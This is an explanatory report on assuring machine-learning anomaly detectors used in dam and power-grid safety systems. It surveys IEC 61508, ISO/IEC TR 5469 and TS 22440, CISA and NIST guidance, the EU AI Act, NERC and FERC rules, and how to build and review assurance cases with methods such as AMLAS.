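The software part of IEC 61508 has tables grading techniques for each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended", and one entry mentions AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, interprets it as advising against any use of AI above SIL 1 and making no recommendation either way at SIL 1.

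The entry is probably narrower than that. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems, gives the entry's title as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which suggests programs that use AI to correct faults while running. A neural network that monitors seepage doesn't do this. The text of TR 5469 appears unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which adds that the entry is under review for future editions. A developer can still use a technique marked "not recommended" if it justifies the choice and the assessor agrees.

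The narrower reading helps a developer less than it seems to, because the other techniques in the tables still apply and some don't suit learned models. An annex to TR 5469 covers them one by one. Black-box testing, statistical testing and tracing each requirement to a test can all be used with learned models. Coding rules work for the software libraries around a neural network but are very difficult to apply to the network itself, and formal proof is possible only for parts of the network. Testing with a few sensor readings may run every line of a network's code while covering only a tiny share of the readings it could receive.

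Under the annex, some of the checks in a well-designed fallback count as evidence. For learned models, it interprets "fault detection" as checking for data unlike the training data, and "graceful degradation" as responding to low certainty, which is close to abstention.

### The third edition

The 2025 draft brings AI into the scope of IEC 61508 under the name "software technology classes". The standard would apply in full to class I, and to class II with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft makes no such provision for class III software, although owners could still use safety integrity levels (SILs) for the hardware it runs on.

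Final voting on the general requirements closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), as did voting on the software part (IEC, 2026). Neither IEC listing gives the result. The final draft of the hardware part had reached IEC by 29 May. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The summary of changes describes the AI text as a clarification of scope and leaves the details to outside guidance, so dam owners will still need that guidance to validate a neural network after the new edition is published. The new edition also has more detailed requirements for people's competence and sets minimum levels of independence for those who verify, validate and assess a system. These changes may matter sooner. A vendor's own data scientists, for example, may not be independent enough to assess their detector.

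### Classes of technology and levels of use

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the original publication of TR 5469, says that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The report is informative and binds nobody, but the draft of IEC 61508 borrows its classes:

- **Class I:** Developers can build and review the technology using existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that make up the difference.
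- **Class III:** No known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

The report puts simple linear functions in class I if engineers set their parameters by hand. The classical regression formula for a dam may also be class I, even though its constants come from data, because an engineer can check each one against the physics. Deep neural networks are more likely to be class II or III. The boundary depends on whether suitable methods exist for a particular use, so two assessors could put the same network in different classes.

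The other half of the scheme describes how a system uses the technology. The examples in the last column apply it to grids and dams.

| Level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | A learned model stops the pumps |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A learned model checks whether a level sensor is healthy |
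| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | AI helps engineers write the pump-stop program |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | AI helps engineers choose a fixed alarm limit |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Early warnings lead to repairs, so the safety function faces fewer demands |
| D | Separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function | A detector in shadow running |

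The report's examples do not include an alarm that staff must answer. If the owner relies on the alarm to prevent harm, A2 seems the closest level. An advisory detector may therefore move from level C to A2 if the owner cuts inspections because of it.

Class I technology can follow existing standards at every level. Class II needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. Class III has no accepted route to use at those levels and is suitable only for level D. The report also restricts levels A1 to C to models that stop learning before they enter service, because continued learning moves a model away from the behaviour engineers tested. The adaptive conformal method learns new weights as it runs, so it would be confined to level D.

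For class II, developers work through three stages: collecting data, training the model and producing outputs. At each stage they choose the properties the system needs, the methods for achieving them and the criteria for accepting the results. The report does not give numbers for these criteria, so developers have to show, for example in an assurance case, that their criteria are consistent with the level of risk people generally accept.

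### The draft requirements in TS 22440

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn these ideas into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, its first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a plant from an AI system, and AI that helps engineers design or check a safety function. Developers are to use it together with existing functional safety standards. The British standards body BSI adds that it applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, gives details for machine learning, and includes general advice on how security threats can affect safety.

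The third part of TS 22440, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. If the new IEC 61508 comes out before TS 22440 is complete, its rule for class II models will refer to unfinished requirements. Until both are available, owners should be wary of vendors that advertise a learned detector as "SIL 2 certified", because the certificate may cover only the hardware or the conventional software around the model.

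### Can a learned model carry a safety function?

Some engineers would let a learned model perform a safety function itself if the evidence is good enough, while others would accept the model only where a conventional function protects the plant when the model is wrong. TS 22440 allows for both designs.

The case for a conventional function starts from the fact that nobody can list in advance every pattern of pressure and seepage that means a dam is eroding, so testers have no complete specification to check the model against. The Institution of Engineering and Technology explains that safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves deterministically and is safe in everything it does. A trained network with fixed weights is deterministic in the narrow sense that the same readings always give the same score, but nobody knows what score it will give to readings it has never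 received.

Supporters of learned safety functions can reply that a conventional function protects only against events it recognises. A float switch that stops a reservoir from overfilling, for example, will not respond to a slow leak. TR 5469 considers AI for safety functions because it may offer new ways to reduce risk. The Institution of Engineering and Technology also thinks developers can close the gap with other kinds of safety argument. In the UK, a developer with no accepted good practice to follow can argue from first principles, though the Institution recommends caution where the consequences could be severe.

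Which side is right depends on the hazard. For overfilling, a conventional switch is cheap, testable and clearly better, so there is little reason to rely on a learned model. For a slow leak, there may be no conventional safety function for the model to supplement. The owner should look for physical protection, such as a better drain or a lower water level, and claim only a modest risk reduction from the detector.

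Modest credit can still be useful. In the earlier SIL example, the plant could tolerate failure on 0.005 of demands. Suppose a conventional function fails on 0.01 of them, and a learned detector and its operators independently deal with half of the events that it misses:

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

The owner then has to show only that the detector and operators succeed at least half the time. Five real events in a row without a failure would support that with about 97% confidence, since 0.5⁵ is about 0.03. A plant with one event every two years would still need about 10 years to collect that evidence, and more than a thousand years to show that the detector alone meets the 0.005 target.

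### Guidance from CISA and its partners

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies published voluntary guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and advises owners to check whether an established technology would do the job before buying any of these. This advice supports testing a classical regression alongside every learned detector.

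CISA recommends testing the AI in stages and checking how it affects safety through delays and incompatible equipment. It doesn't suggest values for the thresholds at which owners should revert to traditional automation or manual control, so each owner has to work them out from its own hazards and response times.

The document discusses human involvement throughout and states that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety. CISA wants operators to check AI output against other sources, including separate sensors and their own senses. Recommendations from an advisory system can go through the owner's existing process for approving changes. That process works for maintenance but would be far too slow for an alarm with a 22-minute deadline, so the owner needs a separate procedure that staff have practised.

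CISA's firmest advice is about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They can hallucinate, and developers usually build randomness into their answers. This advice doesn't rule out a tool that summarises alarms, like the one EPRI is trying out. But if operators act on the summary, an alarm missing from it can affect safety even though a person makes the decision. The owner should therefore keep the full alarm list visible to operators.

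The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing rather than OT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. They also say it is still unclear whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for OT.

### NIST's planned profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun tailoring its general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure, in a document called a profile. Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out the plan in a concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, dated 7 April 2026. The profile, which will be guidance rather than law, is meant to help operators choose risk management practices and tell developers and suppliers what they need from an AI system.

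One example in the note, a plant monitoring system, is close to a dam or grid detector. It resists manipulated inputs and is itself monitored for changes "outside verified regions of validity". Those regions correspond to the validated range. Another example is an AI system whose performance declines gradually and visibly in bad conditions while it alerts human supervisors. The note also lists predictable behaviour, explainability and fail-safe operation as needs the profile should address.

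The note contains no test methods or acceptance limits and gives no date for a draft profile. It invites operators to describe how they use AI and the gaps in existing guidance. A utility can't yet cite the note as evidence that a detector is adequate, but could use its examples to write better questions for vendors.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, binds companies that supply AI systems in the EU (providers) and organisations that use them (deployers). Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as "high-risk". Under Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The original proposal covered all of these except digital infrastructure, which legislators added later. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed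 AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) discusses that proposal alongside IEC 61508.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers property or people's health and safety. For critical infrastructure, Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, narrows this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to operate. One of its examples is a system for monitoring water pressure, so software that only monitors can be a safety component.

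The recital also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The table applies these tests to some typical tools.

| Tool | Safety component under Annex III? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detector whose alarms lead staff to lower a water supply reservoir | Probably | It directly protects the dam and people downstream |
| Learned relay that trips a faulty power line | Probably | It protects people and equipment |
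| Ranking of transformers for routine maintenance | Probably not | A wrong ranking endangers nobody if inspections continue |
| Intrusion detector for a control network | No | Its only purpose is cybersecurity |
| Detector for both cyber-attacks and dangerous pressures | Possibly | Cybersecurity is not its only purpose |
| Detector at a mine's tailings dam | Probably not | The dam does not supply water, gas, heating or electricity |

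Under the EU AI Act, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose as well as its software. A utility that buys a maintenance tool and starts using it as a safety alarm may turn it into a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including certain tools that look for deviations from earlier decision-making patterns. The exemption for those tools concerns decisions, so a detector doesn't qualify merely because it looks for deviations in sensor readings.

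The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document the design, build in automatic logging, declare the system's accuracy and make human oversight possible. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. For infrastructure, the provider normally assesses the system's conformity itself. Deployers have to assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months, which may be too short to capture slow deterioration at a dam. Serious disruption of critical infrastructure has to be reported within two days.

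The EU AI Act sets no minimum detection rate or maximum number of false alarms. Its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The rules generally cover systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, though systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline. Retraining might count as a significant change. Owners should use the amended text to classify their detectors, since older summaries give the wrong date.

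### NERC's reliability standards

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for owners, operators and users of the bulk power system, which is broadly the high-voltage grid and its larger power stations. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and violations can lead to heavy fines.

Several of the requirements address weaknesses that the 2003 blackout exposed. TOP-010 requires transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies control room staff when their alarm software fails. TOP-001 requires an assessment of the grid's condition at least once every 30 minutes, whereas in 2003 MISO's automatic state estimator was out of action for nearly four hours. After a protection system operates, PRC-004 gives owners 120 days to establish whether their own equipment caused a misoperation.

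None of these three standards mentions AI, and the duties they impose don't depend on how the software works. If a utility's main alarm system includes a learned detector, a freeze in that detector could be as serious a compliance problem as a freeze in conventional software. Auditors look mainly for procedures, dated records and proof that the required monitoring exists. The standards set no minimum detection rate, so an operator can satisfy auditors with a detector that runs reliably but misses half of all dangerous events.

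CIP-010, a cybersecurity standard, requires owners of important control systems to record their software and authorise changes to it. It doesn't specify whether retraining a model counts as a software change, so the safe course is to treat it as one.

### US dam safety rules

FERC's Part 12 rules apply to the owners of hydropower projects it licenses. Federal agencies such as the Bureau of Reclamation oversee their own dams, and states regulate most of the others. A state regulator may therefore ask different questions about a detector at a water supply dam, even if the detector satisfies FERC.

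Independent consultants must inspect the larger and more hazardous projects every five years, alternating between a periodic inspection and a comprehensive assessment, which includes analyses of potential failure modes and risk. FERC's engineering guidelines also call for a surveillance and monitoring plan, with levels at which instrument readings require attention or action. A machine-learning detector can help an owner interpret those readings, but the rules don't cover how to justify an alarm threshold that changes with the season.

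Part 12 requires owners to report conditions that affect a project's safety, including "unusual instrumentation readings", preferably within 72 hours of discovering them. A detector with 197 false alarms a year could make this rule hard to follow. An owner should agree with FERC's regional engineer on which checks turn an alarm into a reportable condition and how quickly staff must complete them. The rule also depends on people's willingness to report, which was lacking at Taum Sauk.

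The Part 12 regulations don't mention AI. They neither forbid a learned detector nor accept it as a substitute for the required inspections, so an owner who wants to inspect less often because of good test results has to persuade the regulator.

### The documents compared

| Document | Whom it binds | Evidence required | What it leaves open | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition | Nobody, unless a law, regulator or contract requires it | Proof of meeting every relevant requirement for the chosen SIL | How to verify a learned model | Current edition, from 2010 |
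| IEC 61508, third edition | As above, once published | Existing methods for class I, plus TS 22440 for class II | Any route for class III software | Final voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed 13 November |
| IEC 61511 | As above, in process industries | Hazard analysis, design records and regular tests of safety functions | How to validate a learned model | 2016 edition with 2017 amendment on sale in February |
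| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nobody | Suggested properties, methods and acceptance criteria | Numerical limits, and methods for class III | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Nobody, unless a law, regulator or contract requires it | Planned requirements for AI in and around safety functions | Final requirements | Comments on draft Part 3 closed 11 April |
| CISA guidance | Nobody | Staged tests, logs, human oversight and thresholds for reverting | Values for the thresholds | Published in December 2025 |
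| NIST profile | Nobody | Not yet defined | Test methods and limits | Concept note from April, with no date for a draft |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers in the EU | Risk management, technical documents, logs, declared accuracy and human oversight | Minimum detection rate, and some borderline uses | High-risk rules for infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027 |
| NERC standards | Owners, operators and users of the bulk power system | Procedures, records and monitoring of alarm software | Detection rates and the status of retrained models | In force; the standards described do not mention AI |
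| FERC Part 12 | Owners of FERC-licensed hydropower projects | Independent inspections, failure mode analysis and reports of unsafe conditions | How to justify learned alarm thresholds | In force, with no mention of AI |

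## Assembling and reviewing the assurance case

No standard sets a pass mark for a learned detector, so the owner has to argue that its own evidence is good enough. Owners usually do this with an assurance case, which engineers often call a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. To write one, the owner has to explain how each test result bears on the decision to use the detector, which gives a reviewer specific statements to challenge.

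### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "operators can read the water level within 10 minutes of losing the main display". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as the times from 20 drills. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Here, 20 drills under 10 minutes are enough only if some took place at night and the power was really off.

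Assurance case writers divide a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Many draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of diagram symbols, with separate ones for claims, the reasoning that divides them, evidence, assumptions and context. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the notation. The argument holds only where its assumptions and context hold, so a case written for one pump doesn't cover two.

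A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the case. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds. Suppose an owner claims that a reservoir's float gauge will keep working when the main level sensors fail, because a wiring drawing shows that the gauge has its own cable and power supply.

- A rebutting defeater challenges the claim: the gauge's display went blank when a technician switched off the main panel.
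- An undermining defeater challenges the evidence: the drawing is older than last year's rewiring.
- An undercutting defeater challenges the reasoning: separate wiring doesn't help if ice can jam the gauge and the sensors together.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York's AMLAS method is a template for the part of the case on a learned model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages that run alongside development. Each stage ends with a ready-made argument that the team completes with its own evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a car's emergency braking system, reports that the full process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

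**Scoping.** The team decides which of the plant's safety requirements the model has to meet, allowing for any conventional backup and for the people who check its output. At the imaginary pumped-storage reservoir, one requirement is an alarm within 22 minutes of the water-level reading getting stuck, whatever technology raises the alarm. AMLAS assumes that this requirement is correct, so the owner has to justify it in the safety case for the whole plant.

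**Requirements.** The team turns the plant's requirement into measurable targets for the model's performance and robustness, both of which must be covered. Robustness is how well the model copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. For the reservoir, a robustness target might be the same 22-minute alarm with a noisy sensor. Experts then review the targets, or the team simulates a system that meets them exactly and checks whether the plant stays safe. This can expose targets that are easy to measure but don't make anyone safer.

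**Data management.** The team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. To check completeness, it can divide the operating conditions into bands and look for combinations with no data. Five bands of water level, four pump combinations, three kinds of weather and six faults give 360 combinations, and the team has to justify each one that is missing. It also prepares three datasets, one each for development, the developers' own tests and final verification. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they keep the data hidden from the developers.

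During model learning, developers build several candidate models, compare them on the internal test data and choose one. They log their reasons for choosing the model type, settings and alarm threshold.

During verification, people sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on the hidden data. They may also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that the model has some property. Hawkins and colleagues warn that such proofs can be hard to apply. For example, proving that small changes to an image's pixels don't alter a model's answer reveals little about how the model will perform in rain.

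For deployment, the team tests the model as part of the plant, records the model's likely errors and shows that the plant can tolerate them. The team also has to monitor whether the assumptions behind the tests remain true.

The 2025 version expands the deployment stage. Moving a model to a small industrial computer may require a simpler software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. Paterson and colleagues also distinguish monitoring the model as it runs from checking whether its safety requirements still suit how people use it. Clinical use of an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed hazardous conditions that nobody had identified during design, so its hazard analysis had to be reopened.

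AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers and then stays fixed. A regression that predicts a dam's movement fits this description, but an autoencoder trained on unlabelled readings fits less well, so its developers would have to adapt some of the data and performance requirements. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as its example. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system around the model.

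### Published uses

Paterson and colleagues list applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace, but none at a dam or on a power grid. The closest in purpose is a wildfire alert system. Its developers built a complete argument around two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. These are also the two main errors an anomaly detector can make.

Nuclear engineers have tried both methods, but only in early trials. Imrie and Stefanakos (2025), in *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*, describe adapting AMLAS for a robot arm that would work inside contaminated gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle radioactive material. They used a laboratory mock-up with 3D-printed "fuel pellets". Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, applied SACE to a real glovebox with an imaginary AI controller and had completed the first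 two stages when they wrote the paper. They found that SACE gave no way to confirm that they had considered every relevant environmental condition, so they relied on peer review.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has worked with industry to examine assurance cases for AI systems before anyone depends on the systems. For ONR's 2023 pilot, the consultancy Adelard wrote mock assurance cases for two systems (ONR, *End of project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot*, 2023). *Regulating AI for nuclear security* (Cain, 2024) describes an ONR project on using AI to draw information from a plant to support claims about its structural integrity. This use resembles dam monitoring. A later project looked at two systems that analyse images or video (ONR, 2026). These exercises help regulators and developers agree on what to ask for, but they don't show how well such cases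 work at an operating plant.

### A case for the pumped-storage detector

The top claim for the imaginary reservoir should be narrow enough to test:

*Version 1.2 of the detector is acceptably safe as an alarm for frozen or drifting level readings at this reservoir, while the water rises by no more than 0.5 metres an hour, conditions stay within the validated range, and the float gauge and float switch are working. This permission lasts two years.*

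"Acceptably safe" here means that the pumps stop before the water reaches 0.55 metres above the full mark, even if the detector fails. The claim doesn't cover leaks through the wall or earthquake damage, which need other protection. Seven smaller claims support the claim.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazards:** the team has identified the ways the reservoir can overfill | Failure mode and STPA records that operating staff have checked | A way to overfill that is missing from the records, such as settlement of the wall |
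| **Data:** the tests cover all permitted conditions, and developers never saw the final test data | Table of tested combinations, and a log of who opened the data | A permitted pump combination with no tests |
| **Detection:** the alarm sounds within 22 minutes of a freeze, and before drift reaches 10 centimetres | 60 simulated freezes with a slowest alarm of 21 minutes, drift tests and a year of shadow running | A freeze that takes 23 minutes to detect, or drift that triggers no alarm |
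| **Failure behaviour:** the screen never shows "normal" when the detector is unfit to judge | Tests with a hung program, a lost link and a wrong clock | "Normal" on the screen during any of these tests |
| **Fallback:** the float gauge and switch work without the detector | Power-off and wetting tests, and a survey of the switch's height | A power supply that the gauge and detector share |
| **People:** staff on every shift can read the gauge and decide within 30 minutes | Times from unannounced drills, including nights | A night drill that takes 35 minutes |
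| **Change control:** no untested model, sensor or setting enters service | Version records, and a past score reproduced from stored files | A live alarm threshold that differs from the approved one |

This case fails on the sample test results. The detector missed the growing bias, which defeats the detection claim, and the clock fault defeats the claim about failure behaviour. Both failures should stay on record in the case after the repairs, so that a reviewer can judge whether the repairs address their causes.

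The weekly check against the float gauge is a repair that also changes the argument, because it depends on a technician. If the technician misses a week, a bias growing by 1 centimetre a day can reach 14 centimetres before the next check. The claim about people therefore needs a log of the weekly readings and an alert when one is overdue.

The top claim also depends on all seven smaller claims being true. If reviewers are 95% confident in each, and their doubts are independent, they should be only about 70% confident in all seven together (0.95⁷). A case can therefore support each smaller claim well and still leave considerable doubt about the top claim.

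### How the evidence grows with the role

A detector that only advises can have a much shorter assurance case, provided staff keep doing everything they did before. Cain similarly separates advisory, supervisory and control uses of AI, and suggests introducing them in phases to build confidence and experience. Each column below adds to the evidence in the previous column.

| Part of the case | Advice | Alarm that staff must answer | Automatic action |
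|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The detector doesn't weaken existing monitoring | Staff get a warning in time to act | The plant can tolerate any wrong action |
| Hazards | Ways that staff could misread the output | Missed, late and ignored alarms | Harm from acting wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all |
| Data | Later years that the developers didn't use | Rare events and injected faults | Every operating condition in which the action is possible |
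| Detection | Known events found, and false alarms a year | Share of events caught in time, and the slowest alarms | Wrong actions a year |
| Failure behaviour | The age of the latest score is visible | A separate timer detects a stopped program | Limits outside the model restrict every action |
| Fallback | Existing inspections continue | Staff can switch to independent instruments in time | A separate device stops the action with the detector off |
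| People | Users know the detector's limits | Timed drills on all shifts | Drills in overriding the detector |
| Change control | A record of each version | Repeated tests before each release | Approval from someone outside the project for each release |
| Review | An engineer outside the project | A reviewer independent of the vendor and developers | A separate organisation, with access to the plant |

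The reservoir detector mostly belongs in the alarm column. But the pump controller also acts on an unanswered alarm, so the owner needs some evidence from the last column. The owner has to show that the pumps can stop safely from every operating state and that the grid operator can handle the sudden fall in demand.

### How to review a case

It is better for a reviewer to begin with the plant than with the owner's document, because the reviewer may otherwise follow the document's reasoning and overlook what it leaves out. In a study of a nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown function, Wassyng and co-authors used US nuclear regulations to organise their argument from the assessor's point of view rather than the developer's. Before opening the case, a dam reviewer can similarly write down the questions it must answer.

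To check for missing hazards, the reviewer should walk round the site, talk to operators and list the hazards independently, then compare that list with the owner's. Suppose the owner's team found 15 hazards and the reviewer found 12, with nine on both lists. The team found nine of the reviewer's 12, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all hazards, there are about 20 in total, and the two lists together contain only 18. The true total is probably higher, because both sides tend to think of the same obvious hazards.

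Test data that resemble the training data can make a detector look more reliable than it is. The reviewer should check for leakage and ask whether the same simulator produced both sets. It also helps to find the most similar training event for each test event. If the detector caught 19 of 20 test events that had a close match in training but only four of 10 that didn't, its overall detection rate is 77%, but 40% is the better guide to how it will perform on an unfamiliar event.

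A vendor's figure, such as "98% accurate", can't support a claim unless the reviewer can recalculate it. The reviewer needs the detector's inputs and scores, the event times, the alarm threshold and the number of versions the vendor tried. A vendor that wants to protect its software can instead run a frozen version on the owner's unpublished records while the reviewer watches. If the vendor will neither share the data nor run this test, the reviewer should give the figure no weight.

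Someone should trace each layer of protection on site, from sensor to power supply, to check whether backups share sensors or other equipment, because drawings may be out of date. A single human error can also affect more than one layer. For example, if the same survey sets the zero of the level sensors and the height of the float switch, a surveying mistake makes both wrong, even though they share no equipment.

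Such links are hard to see when different people write different parts of the case. Viger and colleagues wrote a case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, from its own beams. One branch included the claim that certain absorbers could safely take a stray beam, which was true only if the beam had its normal density. A different part of the system had to monitor that density. In weekly joint reviews, the team found six links between branches, all in parts of the argument that dealt with doubts.

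Finally, the reviewer should choose a few tests and have the owner repeat them at short notice. A good choice is a test the team found difficult, such as a night drill with the main network disconnected.

### Refusal or a narrower permission

A weakness in the case doesn't always mean refusing the detector. The reviewer can often permit only the uses that the evidence supports.

| Finding | Decision |
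|---|---|
| A hazard that could kill people has no protection except the detector | Refuse |
| The screen showed "normal" during a dangerous fault, and nobody has fixed the cause | Refuse |
| The fallback and detector share a sensor or power supply | Refuse use as an alarm until the owner separates them |
| The vendor won't provide raw results or a witnessed test | Shadow running only, while the owner collects its own results |
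| Developers used the final test data to adjust the model | Shadow running until new test data are available |
| Too few real events to support the claimed miss rate | Advice only, with all existing inspections |
| No tests with a second pump running | Use with one pump only |
| Successful drills on day shifts but not at night | Use as an alarm by day only, with manual level checks at night |

A narrower permission needs a way to enforce it. If the assurance case covers operation with only one pump, the controller should mark the detector "cannot judge" whenever a second pump starts, since a busy operator may forget a condition written in a long document. The reviewer should also state what new evidence would widen the permission. Otherwise staff may gradually ignore the restriction because nothing bad has happened.

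### The risk of confirming what the authors already believe

A well-known warning about assurance cases is the loss of the British Nimrod XV230, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000. The official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People may make the same assumption about a dam that has stood for 50 years.

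Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, later described a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. His *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists problems including excessive length, obscure language, too little input from operators and audits that checked only the process. Any of these could occur in a detector's assurance case. For example, an auditor might confirm that the owner has filed all 34 AMLAS documents without asking whether the float gauge works.

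Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, argues that the problem lies partly in the method. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion one already holds, among the weaknesses she identifies. An engineer whose task is to show that a detector is safe will naturally look for successful tests and treat failures as exceptions. According to research cited in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), producing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

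Leveson's criticism of safety cases extends to the independent reviewers who might be expected to correct their bias. In The System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* (2014), an email discussion, Andrew Rae summarises her view that a safety case can lead regulators to adopt the mindset of the people who wrote it. Peter Ladkin asks in reply why the engineers who assess civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the same bias. His question fairly challenges the idea that the bias is peculiar to safety cases, since any assessor who depends on a developer's evidence could be misled by that evidence. But the question doesn't show that reviewers of safety cases resist the bias.

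Another reply is to make the search for contrary evidence part of the method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous cases, asks authors to search systematically for defeaters and record them with their answers. It also envisages "countercases", which argue against the system. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that Assurance 2.0 examines the positive argument, the doubts about it, and the remaining doubts, which someone has to accept. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes personal bias and unaddressed hazards among the defeaters to look for.

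This makes it harder to hide a known doubt, but whoever writes the case can still choose doubts that are easy to resolve. Some researchers measure confidence by the share of doubts resolved, such as nine out of ten. A writer could raise that score by adding 90 trivial doubts and resolving them all, even if the one serious doubt remained. Work published by NASA (2016) found little evidence that calculated confidence scores in general are trustworthy.

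The collider study suggests that a search for defeaters works better with outside experts. The researchers had dismissed three possible defeaters as irrelevant, but CERN's engineers said that two of them mattered. The engineers also turned three of the researchers' claims into defeaters and added a new one. For a detector, the owner could ask an operator and an engineer from another plant to make the best case for refusing it. Haddon-Cave's review also recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", which would at least avoid a name that assumes the system is safe.

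### Do assurance cases make plants safer?

There is little direct evidence for the value of assurance cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence poor, although all three work at York and two helped to write AMLAS. They found that much of it comes from interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) describe twelve uses in various industries, but such examples can't show what would have happened without an assurance case.

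The collider study provides better evidence on a narrower question. In about three months, four people built a case with 506 elements and identified 105 possible defeaters. CERN's engineers confirmed 10 relevant ones that the public documents hadn't fully explained. Viger and colleagues calculate that the team found 94% of the relevant defeaters, but this figure excludes any that nobody noticed.

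These results show that writing a case can help people find doubts, but not that CERN was unaware of the 10 defeaters or that the case prevented any damage. The system was mature and well documented, and three of the case's four developers worked for a company that specialises in assurance cases. The study describes the cost as negligible compared with the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system, but a case for a single dam detector could easily take a large share of the project's budget.

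Habli and colleagues think an assurance case should be compared with other ways of spending the same money and effort, such as following detailed technical standards. A dam owner might ask whether three months of an engineer's time would be better spent on the case or on testing gauges and running night drills. To judge the case's value, the owner can record every change to the plant, the tests or the permitted use that results from writing and reviewing it. If a 200-page case leads to no changes, the owner should suspect that its writers set out to confirm a decision already made.
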